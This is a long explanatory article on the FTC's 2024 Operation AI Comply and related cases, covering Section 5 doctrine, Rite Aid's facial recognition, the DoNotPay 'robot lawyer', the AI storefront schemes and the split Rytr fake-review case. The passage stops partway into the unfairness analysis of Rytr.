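# FTC Operation AI Comply and the agency's consumer-protection enforcement on AI

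## The FTC's powers and its AI agenda under Lina Khan

Operation AI Comply was a set of five cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on 25 September 2024. The FTC accused the companies of deceiving customers about what their AI products could do, or of selling an AI tool that helped other people deceive. The best-known company, DoNotPay, sold a "robot lawyer". Three others sold online stores with the promise that AI would make them profitable, and the fifth, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews.

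The FTC is a federal agency for consumer protection and competition. Congress designed it to have five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. It has no AI statute to enforce, so it relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and on narrower statutes and rules. Nearly all arguments about the FTC and AI are about how broadly to interpret "unfair" and "deceptive".

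### Deception, unfairness and proof

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it bears on the decision to buy or use the product (FTC, 2025). Selling "AI bookkeeping" that clerks do by hand would probably meet this test. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone suffered actual injury, as the US advertisers' trade association notes (ANA, 2025).

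The test for unfairness has three parts: the practice must injure consumers substantially or be likely to, they must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and any benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. The company does not have to make a false statement. A shop whose guards throw people out because of a match from an untested face-matching system could break the law even if it never advertised the system.

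The substantiation rule comes from the ban on deception. A company that makes a factual claim about its product implies that it has grounds for the claim, so it must have the evidence before the advertisement runs. For example, a company that advertises an AI translation app as 95 percent accurate must already have tests that support that figure. To decide how much evidence a claim needs, the FTC considers what experts in the field would expect, what the proof would cost, and how much damage a false claim would do. The rule is convenient in AI cases because the FTC can win by showing that the seller never checked the claim, without having to prove that the product fails.

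### How a case runs

An investigation usually begins out of public view. The FTC's main investigative tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, testimony and written answers. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC must go to court to enforce it. Section 6(b) of the Act separately lets the FTC require companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything.

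If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can vote to issue a complaint and handle the case within the agency. The company may then settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability and gives up its right to go to court. The FTC publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment, then decides whether to make the order final. A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge, then the commissioners themselves, then a federal court of appeals.

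The FTC can also sue in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask for an injunction. It tends to do this when it suspects outright fraud, since a judge can halt a business within days and put a receiver in charge of it.

Most companies settle. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026) describe a shift over the past 20 to 30 years from traditional cease-and-desist orders towards consent orders. As a result, the FTC can build up cases on a new technology without a judge ever testing the legal theory behind them.

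### Where the money comes from

It is harder for the FTC to get money back for consumers than to get an order stopping illegal conduct. For decades, judges ordered defendants to repay customers in cases the FTC brought under Section 13(b), although that section mentions only injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this practice in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case in which a lower court had ordered a payday-lending business to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to stop conduct by injunction does not include the power to order repayment for past conduct.

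Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* calls the ruling a "death knell" for redress under Section 13(b), but the FTC could still seek redress in other ways. The most useful is to enforce its trade regulation rules. When a company breaks one of these rules, the FTC can sue for redress regardless of what the company knew. It can also seek civil penalties if the company knew, or plainly should have known, that it was breaking the rule.

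The important rule here is the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers sellers who offer people a way to earn money. They must give buyers a written disclosure at least seven days before the buyer signs or pays, and they may not make earnings claims without written proof. The five cases in the sweep drew on a range of the FTC's authorities, according to Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024). *AMG* explains much of the appeal of this approach. A lawyer who can plead a rule alongside Section 5 can ask the judge to order the customers' money returned. Without a rule, the FTC must first win an administrative order, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

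A company that overclaims for an AI product but breaks no specific rule may pay nothing the first time beyond what it accepts in a settlement. Violating an existing order, however, carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a new violation. In January 2025, the FTC raised the maximum from $51,744. It normally rises with inflation each year, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026, according to a maritime regulator's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

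### Khan's agenda, 2021 to 2023

Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for her critique of Amazon, became chair in June 2021, two months after *AMG*. She held that existing law already covered AI, and repeatedly said that there was no AI exemption from the laws on the books. In 2022 the FTC asked for public comment on possible rules about commercial surveillance, including questions on errors and discrimination in automated decisions, but it never proposed a rule. It pursued its AI agenda through statements, investigations and cases instead.

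In February 2023, FTC staff published guidance on AI marketing claims. The staff asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating what a product could do, whether they had proof that it beat a product without AI, whether they had considered foreseeable risks, and whether the product used AI at all. They also warned companies that they could not avoid responsibility by blaming an outside developer or calling the technology a black box. That April, the FTC issued a joint statement with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The four agencies said that existing law applied to automated systems, and identified skewed data, opaque models and careless use as sources of discrimination. Neither document changed the law, but both made it harder for a company to claim later that it had not been warned.

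In July 2023 the press obtained a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI, which was 20 pages long according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023). According to the law firm Mintz (2023), its two central questions were whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security, and whether it had done so in relation to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm. Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*, described the concerns as the scraping of public data and the publication of false information.

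The question about reputation was less conventional than the rest. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the company has not advertised anything false to that person, who may never have used the product. An ordinary false-advertising case would not fit, so the FTC would probably have needed the unfairness test.

The FTC has announced neither a complaint nor a settlement from the 2023 investigation, so it never had to make the argument in public. The outcome remains unknown, as FTC investigations are non-public and can end without notice. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but those concern later safety incidents.

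### Rite Aid

A December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did test the reach of unfairness. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in some stores to spot suspected shoplifters. It worked with two vendors to build a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, using pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes news stories. Many of the pictures were poor. When a camera matched a customer to the list, employees got an alert on their phones, generally without the match's confidence score. For most people on the list, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

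In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Between December 2019 and July 2020, it sent over 5,000 alerts to stores more than 100 miles from the store that put the person on the list. Employees in the Bronx uploaded one picture in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Another picture set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another incident, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

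Rite Aid did not advertise the system or tell customers about it, and it instructed employees not to reveal it to them or the media. The FTC might have argued that this silence was a deceptive omission, but it alleged unfairness instead. The injury was easy to show because people lost access to medicines, were searched, and were accused of theft in front of their children or coworkers. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about. The FTC gave much less attention to the last part of the test, asserting in one sentence that the benefits did not outweigh the harm and making no attempt to estimate how much theft the cameras had prevented.

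Most of the complaint is about what Rite Aid failed to do, and it amounts to a list of what the FTC expects from a company that deploys such a system:

- assess the risks beforehand (an internal presentation in favour of expansion named only one, "media attention and customer acceptance");
- test accuracy, or at least ask the vendor about it (the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification);
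- keep bad pictures out of the database;
- train the employees who act on the alerts;
- track the errors.

Rite Aid employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts, so neither the company nor the FTC could know how often the alerts were wrong overall. That is why so much of the FTC's evidence consists of alerts that were obviously implausible.

Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) reads the Rite Aid case as the first in which the FTC called discriminatory use of AI an unfair practice. The facts support that reading. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not the largest group. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores. The charge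 itself, though, concerns false matches and the failure to guard against them, so a company whose system misidentified everyone equally could face the same charge.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC also required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to notify people individually if it enrolled them in a biometric security system again. Rite Aid paid no redress. It was in bankruptcy, and in any case *AMG* had closed the FTC's direct route to redress and no FTC rule covered facial recognition. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, and in March the FTC replaced an older data-security order that it had also accused Rite Aid of violating, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

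Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described a pilot programme in a limited number of stores, while the FTC referred to hundreds of stores. Both descriptions may be fair, because according to the complaint, the 130-odd stores in the five-day episode were a majority of the locations then using the technology, which implies a total of fewer than 300. The commissioners approved the case 3-0, but all three were Democrats because both Republican seats were empty.

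### From Rite Aid to the sweep

In January 2024 the FTC opened a competition inquiry into partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, using its 6(b) power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a report published in January 2025, as Khan was about to leave, FTC staff raised the concern that such deals could tie developers to their investors' computing services. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the report's predictions about the future of AI, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support them.

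A rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in April 2024. Scammers who pose as a bank or the tax office were already breaking Section 5, so the rule's main benefit was that it let the FTC seek redress and penalties directly. The FTC also proposed to extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes, and to companies that supply the tools while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers use them for impersonation. The proposed supplier liability resembles "means and instrumentalities", the doctrine at issue in Rytr.

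When the FTC announced the sweep in September, it named Rite Aid and four other cases as forerunners. Automators sold online storefronts in much the same way as three of the companies in the sweep. Career Step allegedly used AI technology to persuade people to enrol in bogus career training. NGL Labs claimed that AI moderated the messages on its anonymous messaging app, which the FTC said it unlawfully marketed to children. CRI Genetics allegedly misled customers about the accuracy of its DNA reports, including by claiming that an AI algorithm did the genetic matching. In these four cases, unlike in Rite Aid, AI was part of the sales pitch.

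### The question of a mandate

Critics questioned the FTC's authority over AI early on. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2023, on the day the OpenAI demand became public, the Republican congressman Dan Bishop asked Khan what authority the agency had for the demand, given that libel and defamation are normally matters of state law. Khan replied that the FTC was asking whether people had suffered substantial injury, which could take many forms, and was not concerned with defamation as such.

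Ferguson wanted more restraint and argued for giving the AI industry "the space to realize its full potential". Proskauer's *FTC Focus* later counted AI among the areas where the FTC of those years tested the limits of its authority. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka and Jung, 2024), from the technology policy think tank, makes a more practical complaint. Jung told the commissioners that their position on AI was scattered across cases, blog posts and statements, so a business would have to read more than two hundred search results on the FTC's website to piece it together. He pointed out that the press release on Rite Aid referred to AI facial recognition, while the complaint never mentioned artificial intelligence. He proposed a single policy statement, open to public comment, that would start from the existing tests for unfairness and deception.

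Proposing that remedy means accepting much of Khan's argument that existing law covers AI. Congress wrote Section 5 broadly, without naming technologies, so that the FTC would not need a new statute for each new way of cheating people. Existing law seems sufficient for false claims about AI products. Her argument is weaker for a chatbot's invented accusation, or for a duty to test software before using it on the public, because people disagree about what counts as an unfair practice in those cases. A court could have resolved some of that disagreement, but Rite Aid settled and the OpenAI investigation never produced a public case.

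## The September 2024 sweep, DoNotPay and the online storefront cases

The cases the FTC announced on 25 September 2024 mostly avoided these disputes. In four of the five, the main charge was ordinary deception, and all five commissioners voted to bring the case. They split 3-2 over the fifth, against Rytr.

Before the announcement, the FTC had sued FBA Machine in June and filed its complaint against Ascend Ecom under seal on 9 September. DoNotPay and Rytr had already agreed to settle, and the three storefront cases were before federal judges.

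| Case | Product | Main charge | Vote | Alleged consumer loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" subscription | False or unsubstantiated claims | 5-0 | No figure | Final order in January 2025, $193,000 |
| Ascend Ecom | Online stores run for the buyer | False earnings claims | 5-0 | At least $25 million | Ban and $25 million judgment in 2025, partly suspended |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and ready-made online stores | False earnings claims | 5-0 | About $9.8 million | Ban and $9.8 million judgment in 2025, partly suspended |
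| FBA Machine | Online stores run for the buyer | False earnings claims | 5-0 | Over $15.9 million | Ban and $15.7 million judgment in 2025, partly suspended |
| Rytr | AI writing assistant | Supplying the means to deceive; unfairness | 3-2 | No figure | Order that the FTC reversed in December 2025 |

The $9.8 million figure for Ecommerce Empire Builders comes from the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The two sides agreed in the order, for one limited purpose, that the judgment equals the injury alleged in the complaint. The FTC's announcement gave no loss figure.

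### What DoNotPay sold

DoNotPay had its main office in London but sold its subscriptions to people in the United States. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a general membership cost $36 every two months, and a plan for small businesses cost $49.99 a month. The features ranged from modest ones, such as making passport photos or finding discounts, to legal work on demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and lawsuits in small claims court.

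DoNotPay called its product the world's first robot lawyer and said it could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its chief executive, Joshua Browder, spoke of replacing the $200 billion legal industry with AI. The company's advertising also warned people not to use "iffy" letter templates without proper legal knowledge, then promised them an "ironclad" letter tailored to their case. It told people who wanted to sue for assault that doing so alone might not be the best approach, and offered them DoNotPay's "expertise".

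The website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that called the robot lawyer's work "astonishingly similar" to that of human lawyers. A high-school student had written it in an opinion piece for High School Insider, a section of the newspaper's website where young people publish their writing.

The product offered much less. Someone who chose "Sue Now" after an assault only had to give the chatbot a short phrase describing the incident. At the end, the chatbot invited further questions or concerns, but it answered anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant message about updating personal details. The customer then received a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. A lawyer would at least have asked when the assault happened, since a claim can expire.

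DoNotPay had built the service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of these had been trained on a comprehensive, current body of US law. Employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced, and the company employed no lawyers who could have tested them. Customers complained that the service did not ask for relevant facts and that its documents were unusable.

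Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, and warned that these could cost $125,000 in legal fees. It required only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the tool did not perform this check.

The complaint also covers DoNotPay's dealings with the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers. In November 2021 the Bar began investigating whether the company was practising law without a licence. Two months later, the chief executive promised to stop using the slogan "world's first robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice. DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed the slogan, the "sue anyone" claim and every product on its website that generated legal documents. The FTC found the slogan and the claim still in use afterwards, and its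 exhibits include TikTok posts from August and app store listings from November. Neither count in the complaint depends on these broken promises, but they make carelessness an unlikely explanation for the company's use of the slogan.

The technology news site Techdirt credits much of the early investigation of DoNotPay to Kathryn Tewson, a legal investigator who began publishing her doubts about the company in 2023. In Techdirt's view, the FTC's complaint confirmed nearly everything she had reported.

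### The two counts

In the first count, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay's claim to operate like a human lawyer was false or unsubstantiated. Under the substantiation rule, DoNotPay's lack of testing would have been enough for the FTC to win, and the complaint does not compare DoNotPay's letters with a lawyer's.

In the second count, the FTC alleged that two of DoNotPay's claims were false. One was that the service could find a website's legal violations from an email address. The other was that a general membership included copyright protection, defamation letters, non-compete agreements and residential leases, which the company had advertised at times when they were not available. Evidence about testing was irrelevant to this count because the dispute was over whether the features existed.

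### The order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* follows the same division. DoNotPay may not claim that a product works like a lawyer or any other human professional unless it already has good evidence from tests, studies or similar work. Qualified people must have done that work objectively, using methods the profession accepts as reliable. The order makes no such exception for the matters in the second count. DoNotPay may not misrepresent its ability to check documents for legal violations, the legal fees it will save people, or what a subscription includes.

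The definition of professional services is broad. It covers work that people have traditionally done and that requires either advanced specialised training or creative talent, with examples including accounting, translation, photography, teaching and veterinary services. If DoNotPay launched an AI tax adviser, the company would need proof before comparing the product to an accountant, even though the FTC never accused DoNotPay of saying anything false about tax.

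DoNotPay also had to pay $193,000, equal to about 5,360 two-month memberships at $36 each, or a year's fees from roughly 890 subscribers. These figures don't measure the harm to customers, because the FTC did not state how many subscribers DoNotPay had or how much it earned from them, and the damage from a bad contract or a badly prepared lawsuit could far exceed the subscription fee. Techdirt called the sum "small potatoes" for a company that had raised over $25 million, but pointed out that companies often get into much more serious trouble if they later violate an FTC order.

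DoNotPay had to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC had described the email as a warning about the limitations of the legal features, but the prescribed text is milder. It states that the FTC considered some of the advertising false or unsupported, that DoNotPay neither admits nor denies this, and that the company has agreed to change its advertising. It does not advise customers to have old contracts or letters checked, though such advice would probably have been more useful to people still relying on them.

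The order is dated 14 January 2025, but the FTC (2025) reported that commissioners voted 5-0 to approve it on 16 January. The press release came out on 11 February, after Ferguson had replaced Khan as chair. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government sues DoNotPay for violating it.

The FTC may use the $193,000 for refunds, but the order does not guarantee any. If the agency considers refunds impracticable, it can spend the money on other relief, such as consumer information, and send the rest to the Treasury. The FTC's page on the case mentioned no refunds as of late January 2026, and the agency does not appear to have announced any. By the time of the proposed settlement, DoNotPay had stopped calling itself a robot lawyer and was advertising an "AI consumer champion".

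### Comments and concurring statements

The FTC received five public comments on the proposed order, two of them from advocacy groups. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted DoNotPay to warn customers that its legal advice might be inaccurate, explain how its AI worked and collect less personal data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before and after a product's release, including audits of the AI developer that supplied DoNotPay. An anonymous commenter wanted a criminal penalty, which the FTC has no power to impose.

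The FTC (2025) left the order unchanged. It told both groups that the relief fitted the allegations, which is a good answer on personal data, since it had not accused DoNotPay of misusing any. On audits, it replied that the company would already need evidence before making claims about performance. That is true, but it makes the duty to test depend on what the company advertises. DoNotPay could still sell an untested letter generator if it described the product modestly enough. In Rite Aid, where the charge was unfairness, the FTC had objected directly to the company's failure to test.

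The commissioners who wrote separately also wanted the case read narrowly. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said he was happy to vote for the complaint and warned that customers' reliance on the company's documents could have "ruinous consequences". But he said that holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else was different from regulating AI as such, which he said Congress had not authorised. He also declined to endorse the California Bar's position. He doubted that aggressively enforcing the lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised something less.

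Khan did not write separately but joined the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024). Holyoak, Ferguson's fellow Republican, stressed that the settlement should not push people back to expensive lawyers or discourage companies from offering cheaper alternatives. She hoped that AI would make many services more affordable, and argued that this depends on people being able to trust companies' claims. Khan and the two Republicans therefore had little to disagree about in a case like DoNotPay.

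### How the storefront schemes worked

The three storefront companies took far more money from each customer. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against Ascend, a buyer typically paid $30,000 to $80,000 up front for a store on Amazon or Walmart. Ascend promised to choose the products, fulfil the orders and handle customer service. The buyer also needed access to at least another $15,000 for stock and agreed to give Ascend a share of the profits. The company called this passive income. Salespeople showed buyers a profit calculator that projected over $200,000 in profit from a single Amazon store in two years.

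FBA Machine and its predecessor, Passive Scaling, used much the same pitch and a similar calculator. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) describes how many of the stores were supposed to make money through dropshipping. When a shopper ordered an item from the client's Walmart store, workers bought it from Amazon or another retailer, shipped it to the shopper and kept the price difference for the store. Amazon and Walmart suspended stores for breaking their dropshipping and intellectual property rules. The client then couldn't access the suspended store's earnings but still owed the credit card company for the stock.

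Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for nearly $2,000 and finished stores for up to $35,000. It advertised profits of $10,000 a month, which the FTC alleged never materialised.

The sales records show how far the results fell short. The calculator for a Passive Scaling store projected about $2.1 million in gross sales over two years, but about 76 percent of the company's 461 known clients with Amazon stores grossed $60,000 or less, and about 14 percent sold nothing. After Passive Scaling rebranded as FBA Machine, 86 percent of its 42 known clients grossed $15,000 or less. Of Ascend's 74 known Amazon clients, 19 percent had no sales and another 23 percent grossed under $5,000.

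These figures alone do not prove that everyone lost money, since more than half of Ascend's known Amazon clients had sales of at least $5,000. The FTC argues that stock, refunds and the companies' own fees used up the revenue in all or most cases, which is easy to believe given the entry price of $30,000 or more.

The Business Opportunity Rule requires sellers to disclose past lawsuits and provide contact details for earlier buyers, and these disclosures could have warned many of these buyers. Clients sued Passive Scaling at least seven times between August 2022 and March 2024, but the company did not give prospective buyers the required disclosure. Ascend gave some people a short list of supposed customers, but most of the phone numbers were inactive and some of those listed were Ascend's own associates or employees.

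Both companies offered to return a client's initial payment if the store did not earn it back in time, but made refunds very hard to get. Ascend declared one client's account delinquent the day before his second anniversary with the company. In October 2023, Passive Scaling suspended all refunds for 120 days and told clients it planned to fund the refunds from current clients' profits.

They also tried to keep complaints off the internet. Passive Scaling's contract barred clients from disparaging the company, even truthfully. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 forbids standard contract terms that restrict honest reviews. After one Ascend client posted a negative review, his spouse received a text message with a picture of a severed head, details about their child and a suggestion that he remove the review. The FTC charged both companies with unfairness for their threats and intimidation.

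### What part AI played

AI had little to do with how these businesses operated. Ascend started in 2021 but didn't add AI to its pitch until about 2023, when it claimed to have built its own AI tool. Passive Scaling promised "fully automated" stores, but a related company hired remote workers, called virtual assistants, who supposedly managed them. The FBA Machine brand, launched in 2023, added claims about AI software and an "AI-powered" tool for adjusting prices. The FTC did not establish in either complaint whether the tools existed or worked.

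The FTC's counts against Ascend and FBA Machine concern earnings claims, threats, illegal contract terms and missing disclosures, with a further count over Ascend's "risk free" guarantee. None depends on a false statement about AI, so the FTC could have brought the same cases if the sellers had never mentioned it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit similarly identifies bold income guarantees and inflated testimonials as the common theme of such cases, with automation or AI as part of the marketing. AI may still have mattered to buyers, because it gave sellers a modern way to explain how a store could earn money without any work from its owner.

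The court orders against Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders prohibit the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase revenue or profitability.

### Judgments and money

At the FTC's request, federal judges temporarily halted all three businesses and placed them under receivers, outside managers who take control of a company and its assets. The defendants settled in 2025, while Ferguson was chairman, and the commissioners approved each settlement 3-0. Each settlement includes a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. Ascend's operators are also banned from selling business coaching, but Peter Prusinowski, the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, may still sell it if he makes no false or unsupported claims.

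The judgments total about $50.5 million. In each case, the defendants must hand over specified assets, and the rest of the judgment is suspended because they cannot pay. If they are found to have misstated their finances, the full amount becomes due.

The judgment in the Ecommerce Empire Builders case is $9,786,124.61. The order, entered on 8 May 2025, required Prusinowski to surrender a rental property in Pennsylvania, four Rolex watches, the balances of investment and retirement accounts, and most of the contents of a safe deposit box. It gives no total value for these assets.

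A judge approved the FBA Machine settlement on 30 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *New Jersey District Court issued ruling in lawsuit against FBA Machine* (2025). The FTC listed the contents of several financial accounts and the proceeds of a property sale against the $15.7 million judgment, again without giving their total value. The owner's wife, whom the FTC did not accuse of running the scheme, also had to surrender money she had received from it.

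The judgment against Ascend is the largest, at $25 million. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered the defendants, in a ruling dated 11 August, to give up company assets, the contents of bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and any proceeds from properties in Florida and California. The order does not give a total value for these assets. The FTC said it would use them to compensate customers, but they are unlikely to come close to $25 million. The agency's original complaint alleged that the operation had taken at least that much from customers and had already dissipated at least as much.

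## The Rytr case, from the split vote to the order's reversal

The FTC objected to a Rytr feature that customers could use to mislead other people. Rytr was the only company in the sweep that the FTC did not accuse of misleading its own customers. The three Democratic commissioners thought offering the feature broke Section 5, and the two Republicans disagreed. Fifteen months later, with only Republicans left on the Commission, the FTC cancelled the order.

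### What Rytr sold

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots and search advertisements. It was free up to a limit, and cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 a month for unlimited text. From April 2021 the use cases included "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried", and a level of creativity, then typed in a name, a title or some keywords. Rytr then generated up to three versions of a review.

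Rytr could write a detailed review from very little input. In one session described in the FTC's complaint, the user typed "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. Rytr produced a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, none of which the user had mentioned. A similarly short request about a roofing company produced a review whose supposed author said he was a roofer and had used the company for over two years.

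According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated over 1,000 and 630 had generated over 100. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. The number of requests may have been much smaller, since Rytr could return three versions at a time, but that would still be too many reviews to reflect one subscriber's honest opinions. A third subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

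The FTC brought two charges, alleging that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive consumers and that offering the feature was an unfair practice. The key allegation was that the feature had "no or de minimis [negligible] reasonable, legitimate use".

### Supplying the means to deceive

The first charge relied on the means and instrumentalities doctrine. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces it to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had falsely labelled its goods as wool. It argued that it had fooled nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible anyway, since it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

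Ferguson sorts the later cases into two kinds. In the first, the supplier sells something that is deceptive in itself or has no use except to break the law. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. It also pursued suppliers of mislabelled art. In the second, the supplier makes a false statement that someone further down the chain repeats to consumers, as when the organisers of a pyramid scheme give recruits misleading sales material.

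Rytr is hard to fit into the pyramid-scheme group. Its software composed the sentences, but Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that users chose the tone and decided whether the review would be favourable and whether to post it. On her view, any false statement was theirs. The majority had a stronger case if the review feature resembled a punch board, so the allegation about legitimate uses mattered a great deal. Ferguson accepted that he might have agreed with filing the complaint if that allegation were true, but he objected that the FTC had offered no facts to support the allegation.

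For a product with both honest and dishonest uses, Ferguson would require the FTC to prove some degree of knowledge on the supplier's part. He cited *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew that the company was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing. The licence itself was ordinary, and the clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception. He also noted that the FTC had dropped supplier liability from its impersonation rule after commenters warned that it would catch unwitting suppliers.

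Even Ferguson's dissent is unclear about how much the supplier must know. In one passage he accepts "reason to know" as enough, but in another he says the government must show that the defendant knew. The difference matters for Rytr because its records contained the usage figures, but the FTC did not allege that anyone at the company had looked at them and drawn the obvious conclusion.

Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organisation, argued in a public comment that Rytr met either standard. It relied on an FTC statement in an earlier case, *Shell Oil*, that a supplier is liable if it has reason to expect that consumers may be deceived. As Ferguson quotes it, however, that statement concerns a company that passes on a false representation, so it helps the majority only if Rytr, rather than the user, counts as the source of the review.

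The software industry's trade group SIIA (2024) supported the other four cases in the sweep but asked the FTC to withdraw this one. It said the FTC appeared to be applying the doctrine for the first time to a product that was not necessarily deceptive. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Waltham Watch*, though the FTC had evidence of knowledge in that case. SIIA's more troublesome point was that a user could just as easily ask Rytr's email tool for a fictitious review, so it was unclear why only one of the 43 uses was illegal.

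### A drafting aid or a source of fakes

The dissenters regarded the feature as a drafting aid. Someone who had used a shampoo on their dog, for example, might read the invented review, remember that the dog's shedding had got worse, and correct the text. Holyoak thought the corrected review would be more useful than one the person had written alone. She also asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions if it expected users to post them blindly, though someone posting fake reviews in bulk would also want variety.

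Consumer Reports replied that honest customers would have to delete most of the invented details and add real ones, so the tool would save them little effort. It found an archived page from 2022 where Rytr listed four steps for creating a review, and editing was not one of them. Consumer Reports overstated its case when it said customers could not add their own details, since the form accepted keywords and phrases.

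Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, noted that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, and argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews. But consumers did not need to buy Rytr for that purpose, because it had a free version and each paid subscription covered all 43 uses.

Some people almost certainly used the feature honestly, but the FTC's figures do not show how many, and the agency did not state the total number of users. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, equivalent to about 11,000 subscribers at any one time if they all paid $29 a month, and more if many were on the cheaper plan. The 630 subscribers who generated over 100 reviews were therefore probably a small minority of Rytr's customers, although many of the others may never have used the review feature.

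The 24 heaviest users alone generated at least 240,000 reviews. It is quite possible that most people who tried the feature were honest but most of the reviews it produced were fake. Neither side explained whether "legitimate use" should be measured by people or by reviews, and the answer could decide the case.

Ferguson also argued that the majority had neglected free speech. He wrote that its theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review. Word does not generate a positive customer review when someone types "dog shampoo", which weakens the comparison. Consumer Reports answered that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. That is true, but it does not fully answer his objection to restricting a writing tool without proof that anyone had used it for fraud.

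In the Federal Register (2024), the FTC set a comment deadline of 4 November 2024. It received eight comments by then, four in favour of the case and four against. In its replies, the FTC (2024) told the critics, who included SIIA and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts". It said it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law. This answered some of the fears about precedent but made the remedy harder to justify, because if a review generator can be legal, it is not obvious why Rytr should be unable to offer a better-designed one.

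### Applying the unfairness test

For the second charge, the FTC had to satisfy the three-part test for unfairness.

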